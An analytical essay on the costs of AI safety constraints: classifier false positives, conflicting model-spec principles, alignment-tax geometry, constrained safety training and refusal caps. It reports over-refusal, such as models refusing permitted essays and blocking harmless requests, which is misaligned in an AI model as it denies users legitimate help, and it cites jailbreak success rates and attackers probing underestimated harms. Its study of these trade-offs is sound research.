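Filters for different subjects probably overlap little, because few harmless requests look like both a virology experiment and a cyberattack. But only a small share of harmless requests could trigger each filter. Suppose each of ten filters covers a different subject that accounts for 2% of harmless requests, and wrongly flags 10% of those. Each filter adds 0.2 percentage points to the overall false-positive rate, for a total of 2%. A biologist whose requests are all on one filter's subject would have 10% of them blocked whether there was one filter or ten. Adding filters for new subjects raises the overall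 rate by affecting new groups of users, while making one filter stricter blocks more requests from the same users.

Using two filters for the same subject can improve protection, depending on how the developer combines them. If each filter catches 80% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, and their errors are independent, then blocking every request that either filter flags stops 96% of harmful requests and about 2% of harmless ones. Blocking only the requests that both filters flag stops 64% of harmful requests and 0.01% of harmless ones. Filters trained on similar data tend to make the same mistakes, so adding the second filter would change both rates less.

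Fable 5's history doesn't show whether adding filters increases false positives, where a filter flags a harmless request. *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards* (Montti, 2026) reported that when the model returned on July 1, 2026, after Anthropic had suspended access, it had a new classifier that could cause false positives. Anthropic's help page now lists four protected areas instead of the original three, adding certain tasks in developing advanced language models. But Anthropic also narrowed the biology filter over the same months, so the overall false-positive rate reflects changes in both the number of filters and their strictness. As of September 2026, the rates were lowest for biology, distillation and language-model development, which implies that the rate was highest for cybersecurity.

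Some checks add no refusals because they don't block anything. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Claude assesses each conversation for misuse after replying and assigns it a priority for human review. On Fable 5, with a false-positive rate of 1%, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful and 94% of the high-priority ones.

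Even with a false-positive rate of 1%, most flags can be wrong. If 1,000 of a million conversations are potentially harmful, the method will flag 780 of them along with 9,990 harmless ones, so only about 7% of its flags will be correct. Reviewers can manage this by checking the highest-priority flags first. If the same check were used to block responses, it would block them in nearly 10,000 harmless conversations.

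## When do constraints conflict, and when do they share a cost?

Written principles can conflict. If a user wants a persuasive paragraph with no caveats, a principle about following instructions favours writing it, but a principle about honesty may not. Two filters can't conflict in this way, because blocking a request satisfies both, though together they can block too many requests. Other principles require the same refusal. A model that declines to find a stranger's home address obeys both a privacy rule and a rule against helping stalkers, so the second rule makes it no less useful on that request.

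### Counting possible conflicts

A list of m principles contains m(m − 1)/2 pairs, so ten principles form 45 pairs and fifty form 1,225. Most pairs never conflict, because few requests involve both principles. But checking every pair can miss conflicts among three or more principles. Suppose an answer must stay under 100 words, cover five topics, and spend at least 30 words on each topic it covers. An answer can follow any two of these rules but not all three, because five topics at 30 words each take at least 150 words.

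Whether two principles conflict also depends on the request. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (Bao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cybersecurity expert who asks for code to analyse vulnerabilities. Refusing is unhelpful and complying may be unsafe, but the model may avoid the choice by asking whether the expert has authorisation. The researchers gave four models 91 prompts that involved conflicting aims, disagreement between groups of people, or missing information. By their standard, 13.7% of the responses handled the difficulty well and another 13.5% did so partly. They present the test as a demonstration rather than a benchmark.

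### How training uses a list of principles

In a prompt, every rule is present for every response, but constitutional training can work differently. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) explains that this training has two stages, supervised learning and then reinforcement learning. In the second stage, a model rather than a person judges which of two responses better fits a principle.

In *C3AI*, Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used a simpler method without the revision stage, drawing principles at random from a list for 11,230 training conversations. If each conversation used one principle, a list of 58 would give each principle about 194 conversations and a list of 15 would give each about 749, so each principle has less influence when the list is longer.

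Sampling also hides conflicts, because no single comparison has to satisfy two opposing principles. Similar comparisons may still receive opposite labels, and the model learns some compromise between them. Principles with nearly the same meaning together come up more often, so they get more weight, as duplicate cost signals do in a weighted sum.

Anthropic's constitution is no longer a simple list. The Decoder reports that the company uses it to create synthetic training data. Each passage's influence then presumably depends on which examples the company generates from it.

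### General principles and shorter lists

A developer could avoid conflicts between principles by using only one. Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, trained models on a single principle, roughly that the model should do what is best for humanity. The largest models became harmless assistants that expressed no interest in power. More detailed lists of principles still gave finer control over particular harms.

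A single principle leaves the model to decide what is good for humanity. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) warns that the model will base this decision on its training data, which may favour some perspectives in ways that are hard to notice before release. Values still conflict under a single principle, but there are no written rules for settling those conflicts.

Kyrychenko and colleagues instead shortened an existing list, Anthropic's earlier constitution of 58 principles. They had a model choose between pairs of responses under each principle, and linked principles that tended to favour the same responses. They then removed redundant principles and kept 15 that fitted reliably into a group, which cut the number of pairs of principles from 1,653 to 105. The table compares a small Llama model with two versions of it, one trained on each list.

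| Test | Before | 58 principles | 15 principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting jailbreaks (higher is better) | 0.447 | 0.580 | 0.679 |
| Handling misuse (higher is better) | 0.493 | 0.700 | 0.688 |
| Exaggerated safety (lower is better) | 0.560 | 0.420 | 0.390 |
| General knowledge | 0.658 | 0.660 | 0.663 |
| School-level maths | 0.460 | 0.492 | 0.484 |

The list of 15 principles did about as well as the list of 58, and better against jailbreaks. Most of the 58 were apparently redundant for these tests. The experiment can't separate the benefit of having fewer principles from the benefit of choosing good ones. That would require a comparison with 15 principles picked at random.

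Neither model followed its principles consistently. When another model compared their responses with the original model's on each of the 58 principles, the trained models won only about 46% of the time on average. They won 63% of comparisons on avoiding aggression but about 25% on friendliness. Kyrychenko and colleagues suggest that specific prohibitions are easier for models to follow than abstract positive aims. The principles may also conflict, and learning to be cautious may have made the models less friendly.

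### Searching a specification for contradictions

*Beyond Preferences* (2026) lists freedom from contradiction as a criterion for a good constitution, but a long document has too many pairs of constraints to check by hand. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) automated the search for conflicts in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*. They started with 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations and sampled 150,000 of the roughly 5.5 million possible pairs. They then had language models write requests that force a choice between the two values in a pair. One request was for a paragraph telling a company's board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve its IT costs, with no caveats.

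Twelve models from four companies answered the requests. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 6 on how strongly it favoured each value, and the researchers used the spread of the scores to measure disagreement. More than 70,000 requests produced substantial disagreement across most of the models.

The researchers then checked answers from five OpenAI models against the company's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. An answer failed if at least two of three judge models rated it non-compliant or ambiguous.

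| Sample of 1,000 requests | At least one model fails | All five fail |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all 12 models | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the OpenAI models | 82.1% | 5.1% |

If five quite different answers all fail, there may be no answer that satisfies every constraint. Zhang and colleagues found such cases when a request could serve either research or harm. Granting the request broke a safety rule, and refusing it broke the principle "assume best intentions".

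A failure by all five models doesn't prove that the specification contradicts itself, because the models may share a fault. For example, all five refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although under the specification they should present views from across the spectrum of opinion. The judges were also unreliable, since any two agreed on only 68% to 77% of answers. And because the requests were designed to force a choice, the failure rates don't apply to ordinary use.

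A specification can also be too loose to distinguish good answers from poor ones. When a user in a dangerous area asked how to build weapons for self-defence, every OpenAI model declined to explain how to make a gun. Only some suggested other ways to stay safe, but all the answers passed. *Mind the Gap* (2026) points out that conflicting or incomplete principles leave the decision to annotators and training algorithms.

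### Many rules or a few firm limits

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) acknowledges that the company's goals, such as empowering users and preventing serious harm, can conflict. It tells models to settle conflicts by a chain of command, in which OpenAI's rules come first, then the developer's instructions, then the user's. This ranking settles many possible conflicts. If 50 rules are spread as evenly as possible over three levels, only 392 of the 1,225 pairs are on the same level, where the ranking can't settle a conflict.

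Explicit rules are also easier to test and correct. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests that measure how well models follow OpenAI's Model Spec. OpenAI also keeps revising the text. An August update added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits, and removed outdated guidance for older models (OpenAI, *Model Release Notes*, 2026). The drawback is that adding a rule to a list of 50 creates 50 new pairs to check for conflicts.

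Anthropic agrees that specific rules make a model more predictable and easier to test, and it keeps a few "hard constraints" for the highest-stakes cases. But it argues that rules can work badly in situations nobody anticipated, or when a model follows them too rigidly. It therefore explains the reasons behind its principles and compares the model to experienced professionals, whom people trust to use judgement instead of a checklist.

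Hard constraints that only forbid actions can't conflict with each other, because the model can satisfy them all by declining. Other considerations can still conflict, and the model has to settle each case by judgement, so the outcome is harder to predict from the document. In practice, OpenAI and Anthropic differ less than this contrast between hard constraints and judgement suggests, since OpenAI lets users and developers override most of its guidelines and Anthropic keeps some absolute limits.

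### The angle between safety and capability

Two aims can also conflict, even when their wording doesn't, because both depend on the same parts of the model. In *What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?*, Young (2026) describes this conflict mathematically. A model represents the text it processes as a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Young assumes that moving the point in one direction makes the model safer and moving it in another improves a capability such as reasoning. The angle between these two directions is α.

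Training can move the point by a total distance of at most B, the change budget, which comes from the drift penalty. Suppose training changes the capability by C, where a positive number is a gain. This uses C of the budget along the capability direction and leaves √(B² − C²) for movement at right angles to it. The first movement changes safety by C × cos α, and the second can add up to sin α × √(B² − C²). The largest possible safety gain is therefore

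S = C × cos α + sin α × √(B² − C²).

| Angle | Capability change at the largest safety gain | Safety gain with capability fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 60° | +0.50B | 0.87B |
| 90° | 0 | 1.00B |
| 120° | −0.50B | 0.87B |
| 150° | −0.87B | 0.50B |
| 180° | −1.00B | 0 |

When the safety and capability directions are 120° apart, moving straight in the safety direction gains the full B of safety but reduces capability by 0.5B. Moving at right angles to the capability direction loses no capability and still gains 87% as much safety. If the developer accepts a capability loss of 0.1B, the safety gain rises to 91% of the maximum. Gaining the last 9% means losing another 0.4B of capability.

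Young describes the trade-off as unavoidable at an angle of 0°. That doesn't fit the paper's own definitions, in which a positive C is a gain. At 0°, the formula becomes S = C, so safety and capability rise together. They conflict only when the angle is above 90°.

Young's "tax rate", cos² α, has the same problem, because squaring removes the sign. It is 25% whether α is 60° or 120°, although the largest safety gain raises capability at 60° and lowers it at 120°. The rate correctly measures how much safety developers give up by holding capability exactly fixed, but it doesn't show whether they needed to.

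### Protecting several abilities

Each additional ability that a developer holds fixed can reduce the room for safety training. Suppose the directions for the protected abilities are at right angles to each other, and each is at about 96° to the safety direction. Holding ten abilities fixed then leaves 95% of the possible safety gain, 50 leaves 71%, and 100 leaves none.

Young notes that the total tax can be smaller when abilities overlap, but it can also be larger. For example, two abilities might lie in the same plane as the safety direction, one at 80° to it and the other at 100°. Holding either fixed reduces the safety gain by only 1.5%. Holding both fixed prevents any gain, because every movement within the plane changes at least one of them. If the developer only requires that neither ability gets worse, training can move 10° away from the safety direction and keep 98.5% of the gain.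 Requiring an ability to stay exactly the same can therefore reduce the safety gain far more than requiring that it not get worse.

### Two safety aims and one ability

Young applies the same geometry to two safety aims, such as avoiding harm and protecting privacy, when training must hold one capability fixed. Let ρ be the cosine of the angle between the two aims, and let a and b be the cosines of their angles to the capability. The angle θ between the aims that remains once capability is fixed satisfies

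cos θ = (ρ − ab) / √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)).

The next table applies this to three cases and shows the largest gain that both aims can make equally.

| The two safety aims | Capability free to change | Capability fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Same direction, at 120° to capability | 1.00B | 0.87B |
| At right angles, both at 120° to capability | 0.71B | 0.50B |
| At right angles, one at 60° and one at 120° to capability | 0.71B | 0.71B |

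In the first case, the two aims share a single loss, so adding the second causes no further loss. In the second, the aims must share the change budget, and both reduce the same capability. In the third, one aim raises the capability as much as the other lowers it, so keeping the capability fixed causes no loss.

Young describes cases like the third as ones where preserving a capability improves the trade-off between safety aims. Young measures each aim's gain as a share of the maximum gain possible for that aim with capability fixed. Fixing capability lowers that maximum, so the share rises even though the actual gain is 0.71B either way. The result is therefore consistent with the rule that an added constraint can't raise the optimum.

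Some of the conflict may shrink as models grow, because unrelated features overlap by chance when a model has to fit many of them into limited space. With 100 unrelated abilities and 4,096 dimensions, Young's formula implies that chance overlap would reduce the available safety gain by only about 1%. Overlap that comes from the tasks themselves would remain. Young expects this kind of overlap for persuasive writing, which draws on the same skills as manipulation, but not for arithmetic or translation.

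Young ran no experiments. The theory covers only small changes and average behaviour, and it assumes that safety and capabilities correspond to straight directions. If it holds, a developer could measure the angles before safety training to predict which abilities will decline most.

### Training around other abilities

Two recent methods try to put the zero-cost strategy into practice. Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, restrict how safety training can change each layer of the network. A layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights, W. The researchers collect the inputs K that 1,000 examples of common-sense questions, maths and code produce. If training changes the weights by Δ, and ΔK = 0, then

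(W + Δ)K = WK,

so the layer treats those examples exactly as before. The permitted changes form what mathematicians call the null space. For example, if the third number in every input were zero, training could freely change the weights that multiply it. Real inputs vary at least slightly in almost every direction, so the method also permits changes in directions where they vary very little.

| Test | Llama 3 8B, before | After | Qwen2.5 7B, before | After |
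|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks, HarmBench | 7.5% | 0.2% | 13.8% | 0.5% |
| Successful attacks, SORRY-Bench | 34.2% | 16.8% | 41.9% | 19.5% |
| School-level maths | 75.4% | 76.4% | 81.7% | 82.0% |
| Instruction following, AlpacaEval | 96.2% | 93.2% | 94.4% | 94.3% |
| Programming | 13.4% | 13.4% | 24.1% | 24.1% |

Both models became much safer with little loss of ability. Ordinary reinforcement learning without a drift penalty also made the models safe but damaged other abilities. Adding the penalty protected those abilities but left the models less safe. Some of the safety gain may come from over-refusal, which none of the 14 tests measures.

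In Young's theory, this strategy causes no loss of capability at any angle, and overlap between safety and capability would instead reduce the safety gain. Young takes the small loss of ability as a sign that the two barely overlap in current models, but the more relevant evidence is that the restricted models stayed about as safe as those trained without a penalty.

In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) protect far fewer directions. They use small sets of examples to find the two gradients that most directly affect helpfulness and truthfulness, and remove the part of each safety update that lies along them. If the safety update is (3, 4) and the protected direction is (1, 0), the update becomes (0, 4). A step of the same length then improves safety 80% as much. Because the directions shift during training, the method recalculates them every few steps.

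The next table shows the results of supervised fine-tuning followed by training on pairs of better and worse responses. Higher is better in every row.

| Test | Qwen2.5 7B: before | Ordinary | Projected | Llama 3.1 8B: before | Ordinary | Projected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongReject (safety) | 44.8 | 95.5 | 97.1 | 56.6 | 99.9 | 94.5 |
| WildChat (safety) | 16.0 | 65.8 | 63.6 | 15.8 | 59.4 | 45.8 |
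| IFEval (instruction following) | 64.3 | 51.9 | 64.0 | 67.3 | 43.3 | 57.7 |
| SimpleQA (facts) | 3.3 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 1.9 | 0.3 | 3.3 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 73.5 | 72.1 | 70.6 | 71.1 | 69.0 | 70.0 |

Projection recovered nearly all of Qwen's lost instruction following and more than half of Llama's, but it made Llama somewhat less safe. Sun and colleagues report that Llama's average gain over ten tests rose from 19.7% to 33.0%, but this figure averages percentage changes from the starting scores. The starting score on SimpleQA is so low that three points on that test account for more than the whole improvement. Without SimpleQA, the average gain would be higher with ordinary training (31.4%) than with projection (28.6%). The individual scores are therefore a much better guide.

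### Does safety have directions of its own?

In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) looked for a subspace, or set of directions, that affects only safety. For each of five Llama and Qwen models, they identified the directions in which safety training had changed the weights most, then trained the model further on either 20,000 maths problems or 4,000 harmful examples.

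Keeping only the part of the new training that lay in these directions made both the maths training and the harmful training more effective than keeping an equally large part in random directions. The directions therefore seem to matter for learning in general. The researchers also trained models on a mixture of 80% maths and 20% harmful examples. Removing the same directions from the result reduced both harmfulness and accuracy in maths.

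Ponkshe and colleagues directly compared the weight changes from different kinds of training, in case the safety directions lay elsewhere. The changes from harmful training often overlapped more with those from maths training than with those from safety training. The models' internal responses to harmful and harmless prompts also overlapped, and responses to two sets of harmful prompts were sometimes less alike than responses to a harmful set and a harmless one.

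This is good evidence against a separate safety subspace, but the projection methods only require part of a safety update to lie outside the protected directions. Two directions 60° apart overlap considerably, for example, yet the component of one at right angles to the other still has 87% of its length. Ponkshe and colleagues also filtered the weight changes after training had finished, whereas Niu and colleagues restrict every step, so training may reach the same behaviour through different weight changes. Their models' weights moved further than under ordinary training, which is consistent with training having taken a less direct route.

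Overlap still limits what projection can achieve. When Niu and colleagues increased the number of protected examples from 500 to 2,000, the models kept more of their abilities but became less safe. Projection also mainly protects the abilities it is set up to protect. When Sun and colleagues protected only helpfulness in Qwen, it scored 1.9% on SimpleQA, compared with 3.2% when they protected only truthfulness. A harder test would be to train models to the same level of safety with and without projection, then compare their over-refusal rates and their abilities outside the protected set.

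## Can the cost be budgeted in advance?

Developers can't budget a fixed loss of usefulness per rule, because the loss varies too much from rule to rule. They can still set limits before building a system. They can decide how much weight each constraint carries against usefulness, leave a margin for errors in the estimates of harm, limit how often rules may fail, or cap false refusals.

### Ranking constraints by price

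To decide which constraint to loosen, a developer should multiply each one's shadow price (the helpfulness gained per unit of loosening) by the acceptable change in its threshold, then compare the results. Ranking by shadow price alone can mislead because the ranking depends on the units. Suppose a privacy constraint has a shadow price of 2 and its threshold could acceptably rise by 0.01, while a constraint on medical advice has a shadow price of 0.5 and its threshold could rise by 0.1. Loosening the privacy constraint gains at most 0.02 in helpfulness, while loosening the medical constraint gains at most 0.05.

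Training with adjustable multipliers supplies these prices, but only if the scorers are accurate. Han (2026), in *Safety as a Budget*, trained a small model for images and text with a limit of 10% on harmful answers and 10% on refusals of harmless requests. If a constraint's multiplier settles at a positive value below its maximum, then

true rate = limit − bias,

where the bias is how far the scorer's average exceeds the true rate. One scorer put refusals at 18% when the true rate was 2%. With a bias of 16 points, the limit of 10% amounted to demanding a refusal rate of −6%. The multiplier therefore kept climbing, and reached between 1.5 and 3.0 in three training runs. A developer who ranked constraints by price would have thought the refusal limit costly, although it was slack and its true price was zero.

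Correcting the scorers with about 200 labelled responses per question kept the refusal multiplier near zero. This also made the model safer, because the inflated multiplier had been pushing it to answer. Harmful answers to test prompts fell from 7.6% to 4.8%.

The harm multiplier from an unfinished training run can also be misleading. With a more accurate scorer, the multiplier peaked at about 2 and ended at 1.42, and the model gave harmful answers to 7.6% of test prompts. When Han trained again with the weight fixed at 1.42, the model gave harmful answers to 12.0%, about the same as with no limit. A fixed weight of 2 reduced this to 8.1%. The multiplier had probably not reached its true value after 80 training steps.

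*Safety Game* (2025) avoids retraining by choosing among several ready-made answers to each request, subject to a limit on risk. Safety and the number of requests answered both changed smoothly with the limit, so a developer could estimate the loss of usefulness by trying two nearby limits. But no method of this kind can estimate the loss from a new constraint until the developer can score or enforce it.

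### Carrying the protection level over to harm estimates

To apply the protection level, Γ, to a language model, a developer could sort risky requests into n kinds and decide what share xⱼ of each kind should get a detailed answer. If aⱼ is the estimated harm from answering every request of kind j in detail, and b is the total harm allowed, the limit is

a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + aₙxₙ ≤ b.

If each estimate may be wrong by up to dⱼ, the developer protects against Γ of them being wrong at once by reserving the sum of the Γ largest values of dⱼxⱼ. All n estimates belong to a single limit on total harm, so Γ is still a number of estimates rather than a number of rules.

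With 20 estimates, the simple bound requires a Γ of √(2 × 20 × ln 100), or about 13.6, to keep the chance of exceeding the limit to at most 1%. If every error could use up the same amount, the reserve is 68% of what full protection would need. The sharper bound from Bertsimas and Sim lowers Γ to about 11.5 and the reserve to 57%.

Unequal errors reduce the saving. Suppose five errors could use up 4 units each and the other 15 could use up 1 each. Full protection reserves 35 units, and a Γ of 13.6 reserves 28.6, or 82% as much. Large savings require hundreds of independent estimates. A developer could score thousands of responses, but if one cost model produced all the scores, their errors would not be independent.

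Even the modest saving depends on assumptions that often fail for language models. One is that average harm is linear in the model's weights, which it isn't. The developer can still calculate the reserve for a finished model, but isn't guaranteed to find the most helpful model that leaves enough room for it.

The calculation also needs a maximum size for each error. If harm scores run from 0 to 1 and the estimate for one kind of request is 0.1, the error could be as large as 0.9. A smaller maximum has to come from testing, and errors on unusual requests may exceed it.

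Even if the cost model overestimates and underestimates harm equally often, training favours the answers whose harm it underestimates. Suppose ten answers are equally useful and equally harmful, and the cost model scores each one 0.2 too high or 0.2 too low with equal probability. Training that picks the lowest score will choose an underestimated answer unless all ten are overestimated, which happens about once in 1,000 cases. Scorers can also be biased from the start. Han found that the refusal scorer's bias stayed between 14 and 18 points throughout a run, while the harm scorer initially underestimated harm by 24 points.

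When cost models share training data, their errors are probably not independent, because one labelling mistake can affect them all. Suppose there are 20 errors, each of which can use up one unit of the reserve, and half of each error comes from a shared source. Suppose also that the shared part and each separate part are always at their maximum size and are equally likely to be positive or negative. A reserve of 13.6 units then fails 2.9% of the time, although the developer allowed only 1%. If the shared source accounts for four fifths of each error, the reserve fails about half the time.

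The reserve can be too small when users deliberately look for requests whose harm the developer has underestimated. Suppose the 20 kinds of request are equally common and have the same estimated harm, and each estimate may be wrong by one unit per request. A Γ of 13.6 then reserves an average of 0.68 units per request. If an attacker finds one kind whose harm is underestimated by a full unit and sends only requests of that kind, the harm exceeds the estimate by one unit per request. Against such users, the developer has to plan for the largest single error. A developer can still use Γ to express how cautious they want to be, but the 1% figure would have no firm basis.

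### Robust methods for reward models

Researchers have used related methods to protect training against errors in reward models. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) lists earlier work that trains several reward models, called an ensemble, or uses a score near the bottom of the plausible range. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that several of these methods are special cases or approximations of one formula:

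cautious reward = −β × ln(average of e^(−r/β)),

where r is the score from each reward model. With a large β the result is close to the average score, and with a small β it is close to the lowest. Suppose eight of ten reward models give a response a score of 2, and the other two give it −2. The average is 1.2 and the lowest score is −2. With β equal to 1, the formula gives −0.46, so two dissenting models are enough to make the response unattractive.

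*Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2024) combines the objective under one trusted reward model with the worst value of that objective under a set of alternatives. The researchers don't use the worst case alone because it tends to give mediocre results everywhere. In their experiments, the combination did better than ordinary RLHF on several standard tests.

Both approaches depend on the reward models making different mistakes. If all ten overrate the same response, their agreement makes it look reliable. Yan and colleagues save computing power by building their reward models on one network, which makes shared mistakes more likely. Hahami and colleagues cite earlier evidence that using the lowest score can work worse than averaging when the ensemble is small or its members are too alike. Both β and the weight on the worst case let a developer choose how cautious to be,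 but neither corresponds to a number of wrong estimates, as Γ does, or to a known chance of exceeding a harm limit.

### Dividing a failure allowance

A developer can also limit how often the assistant may break at least one rule, and divide that limit among the rules. For example, a 5% limit divided equally among 20 rules allows the assistant to break each one 0.25% of the time. The chance of breaking at least one rule is never more than the sum of the chances of breaking each, so if every rule stays within its share, the overall rate stays within 5% however the failures are related.

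Making no assumption about independence gives the developer only slightly smaller allowances than assuming independent failures would. If the failures are independent, the total is 4.88%, and the developer could raise each rule's allowance only to 0.256%. But if all 20 rules always fail together, the total is 0.25%, and each allowance could be 20 times as large.

The division needn't be equal. The developer could allow two rules about severe harm to fail only 0.01% of the time each, which leaves about 0.28% for each of the other 18.

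The developer has to know how often each rule fails while the others apply, and low failure rates take many tests to establish. A rule must hold in 1,197 independent tests in a row before the developer can be 95% confident that it fails less than 0.25% of the time. Only 59 responses that obey every rule are needed to be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of responses break any. The divided allowance is therefore most useful for setting targets during design and finding the rule that misses its target. The final check takes fewer tests if it covers all the rules together.

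A threshold that just meets a risk limit in testing can exceed it on new data. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (2026) reports that thresholds chosen this way exceeded the limit in 51.7% of settings, though usually by little. That is roughly the rate expected by chance, because a threshold at the limit in one sample has about an even chance of exceeding it in another. A stricter statistical procedure gave a guarantee, but with a risk limit of 5% it could certify only 21.3% of the policies. A limit of 0.25% would be even harder to certify.

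The main weakness of a failure allowance is that it limits how often an assistant breaks rules but not how much usefulness it loses. An assistant could meet all 20 targets for safety rules by refusing every request.

### Capping false refusals

A refusal cap limits the loss of usefulness directly. The developer decides what share of harmless requests the system may refuse, then makes the system as safe as possible within that limit. This requires a representative sample of harmless requests and a reliable way to recognise refusals.

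*Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (Cognetti and Krishnamachari, 2026) tested a filter on a small language model, using 720 harmful prompts and 250 harmless ones that resembled them. The filter scored how harmful each prompt was with Jev, a model that answers a yes-or-no question with a probability.

| Filter | Harmful prompts answered | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.2% | 1.2% |
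| Block prompts scoring at least 0.9 | 6.5% | 1.6% |
| Also check answers to prompts scoring 0.3 to 0.9 | 5.6% | 4.0% |
| Block every prompt scoring at least 0.5, with no answer check | 2.4% | 10.8% |

A 4% cap on refusals of harmless prompts rules out only the last filter. Blocking the highest-scoring prompts reduced harmful answers by 67 percentage points and caused one more harmless prompt to be refused. Adding the answer check reduced harmful answers by only one more point but caused six more harmless prompts to be refused, which accounted for most of the refusals allowed by the cap. With thresholds tuned to the same cap, the two-stage filter did slightly better than a single threshold on these prompts, but not consistently on prompts not used for tuning.

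A small sample also makes it hard to know whether a system meets the cap. Ten refusals in 250 prompts is 4%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 2.2% to 7.2%. Conformal calibration allows for sampling error when setting the threshold. With 999 harmless requests, for example, a developer can set the threshold at the tenth-highest score. A new harmless request from the same population then has at most a 1% chance of scoring higher.

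*ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to classifiers that screen emails. With Claude Sonnet 4, false alarms fell from 4.0% to 0.8%, but the share of bad emails detected also fell, from 93.8% to 87.5%. The guarantee no longer holds if the mix of legitimate emails changes. A cap on an assistant's refusals would likewise stop holding if the assistant gained many users in medicine or computer security. Deliberate attacks are less of a threat to an estimate of refusals than to an estimate of harm, because harmless users have no reason to search for requests that trigger a refusal.

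A cap can also reveal a loss of usefulness that harm scores don't measure. When Han told the untrained model to decline harmful requests, it gave harmful answers to 5.0% of test prompts, almost as few as the model trained with corrected scorers. But it refused 25% of the harmless prompts, compared with 4% for the trained model.

Like any average refusal rate, the cap can hide problems such as weakened answers and much higher refusal rates for some groups of users. It also sets no limit on harm. A developer can set separate limits for the two kinds of error, as *LiSA* (2026) does for stored guidance that favours refusing and guidance that favours answering, but the system may be unable to meet both.

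### A worked example with 20 rules

In this invented example, a company's assistant answers staff questions under 20 rules. The developer tests it on 1,000 questions, and it answers 800 correctly without the rules and 700 with all 20. All 700 of those questions are among the 800, so adding the rules loses 100 correct answers.

The developer removes one rule at a time from the full list to find out which rules are responsible, and also tests each rule alone to check for overlap.

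| Rule | Questions regained by removing it | Questions lost by adding it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Use only the staff handbook | 30 | 30 |
| Don't give legal advice | 0 | 40 |
| Refer contract questions to the legal team | 0 | 40 |
| Answer in under 100 words | 20 | 0 |
| Quote every relevant policy in full | 20 | 0 |
| Don't discuss salaries | 10 | 10 |
| The other 14 rules | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | 80 | 120 |

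Neither sum equals the true loss of 100. The two legal rules overlap on 40 questions. Either rule alone is enough to lose them, so removing only one regains nothing. The word limit and the quotation rule conflict on 20 questions, so removing either regains all 20.

The order of removal determines which rule seems responsible. If the developer removes the ban on legal advice first, removing the ban gains nothing and then removing the referral rule gains 40 questions. In the opposite order, the ban seems to cause the whole loss. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same problem in teams of AI agents, where removing any one agent appears to make no difference if every agent has an identical copy.

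The Shapley value, a method from game theory, avoids this by averaging each rule's effect over every possible order. It attributes 30 lost questions to the handbook rule, 20 to each legal rule, and 10 each to the word limit, the quotation rule and the salary rule, for a total of 100. An exact calculation can require results for every combination of rules, and 20 rules have more than a million combinations, so developers usually sample some of the orders.

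Comparing the lists of questions lost or regained in each run takes fewer runs than testing every pair of rules. Testing with no rules, with all 20 rules, with each rule removed and with each rule alone takes 42 runs, while testing every pair would take another 190. The lists would show that the two legal rules lose the same questions, and that removing the word limit regains the same questions as removing the quotation rule. The developer can then test just those two pairs.

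Both tests could miss some losses. Suppose the model fails a question whenever rules A and B are both present, or rules C and D are. Adding any one rule on its own doesn't cause the failure, and removing any one from the full set doesn't fix it. The developer can find such cases by looking for questions that the model answers correctly without the rules and fails with all of them, but that neither test identified.

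Small effects may also be due to chance. If rerunning the same test turns about 50 correct answers wrong and 50 wrong answers correct, the total typically shifts by about ten questions, as much as the salary rule's whole effect. *llmSHAP* (2025) also notes that some of the mathematical guarantees of Shapley values can fail when a model's output changes between runs.

*More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) tested all 32 combinations of five additions to an AI agent, such as tools and planning instructions. These are not behavioural rules, but they show the same problem. On questions that require several facts, a small Llama model with tools alone scored 0.233, averaged over ten runs. Adding structured-reasoning instructions lowered the score to 0.215, and adding self-review instead lowered it to 0.193. If these losses added up, the score with both would be 0.175, but it was 0.220. Self-review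 lowered the score on its own but raised it slightly when structured reasoning was already present. Of these differences, only the drop from self-review alone was statistically significant.

Adding up separate effects still explained 92% of the variation across the 32 combinations. Much of this probably comes from tools, which raised the average score from 0.043 to 0.204. Adding up separate effects can therefore identify one dominant component and still give wrong estimates for the smaller ones.

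Counting rules would have been a poor way to budget in this example, since 14 of the 20 had no measurable effect. Kutomanov hopes to develop a meter that converts any prompt into an equivalent number of word-replacement rules. A developer could then compare that number with the model's measured capacity. The meter would measure the burden of following instructions, but not the loss of useful answers that a rule forbids.

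### Should some rules have no price?

Weighing every rule against helpfulness implies that enough helpfulness could justify breaking it, and some people reject this for the most serious harms. Chittepu and colleagues object that treating safety as a trade-off against helpfulness can lead to unacceptable responses in sensitive areas. Anthropic's constitution likewise places a few bans, such as the one on helping with bioweapons attacks, above any amount of helpfulness.

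The argument for such a ranking is that a large enough benefit can outweigh any finite penalty for harm. Suppose a model subtracts 1,000 times the estimated harm from the estimated benefit. If a user's prompt makes the estimated benefit high enough, or the estimated harm low enough, the model may still give a dangerous answer. There is also little data for setting the penalty for harms as rare and severe as a biological attack.

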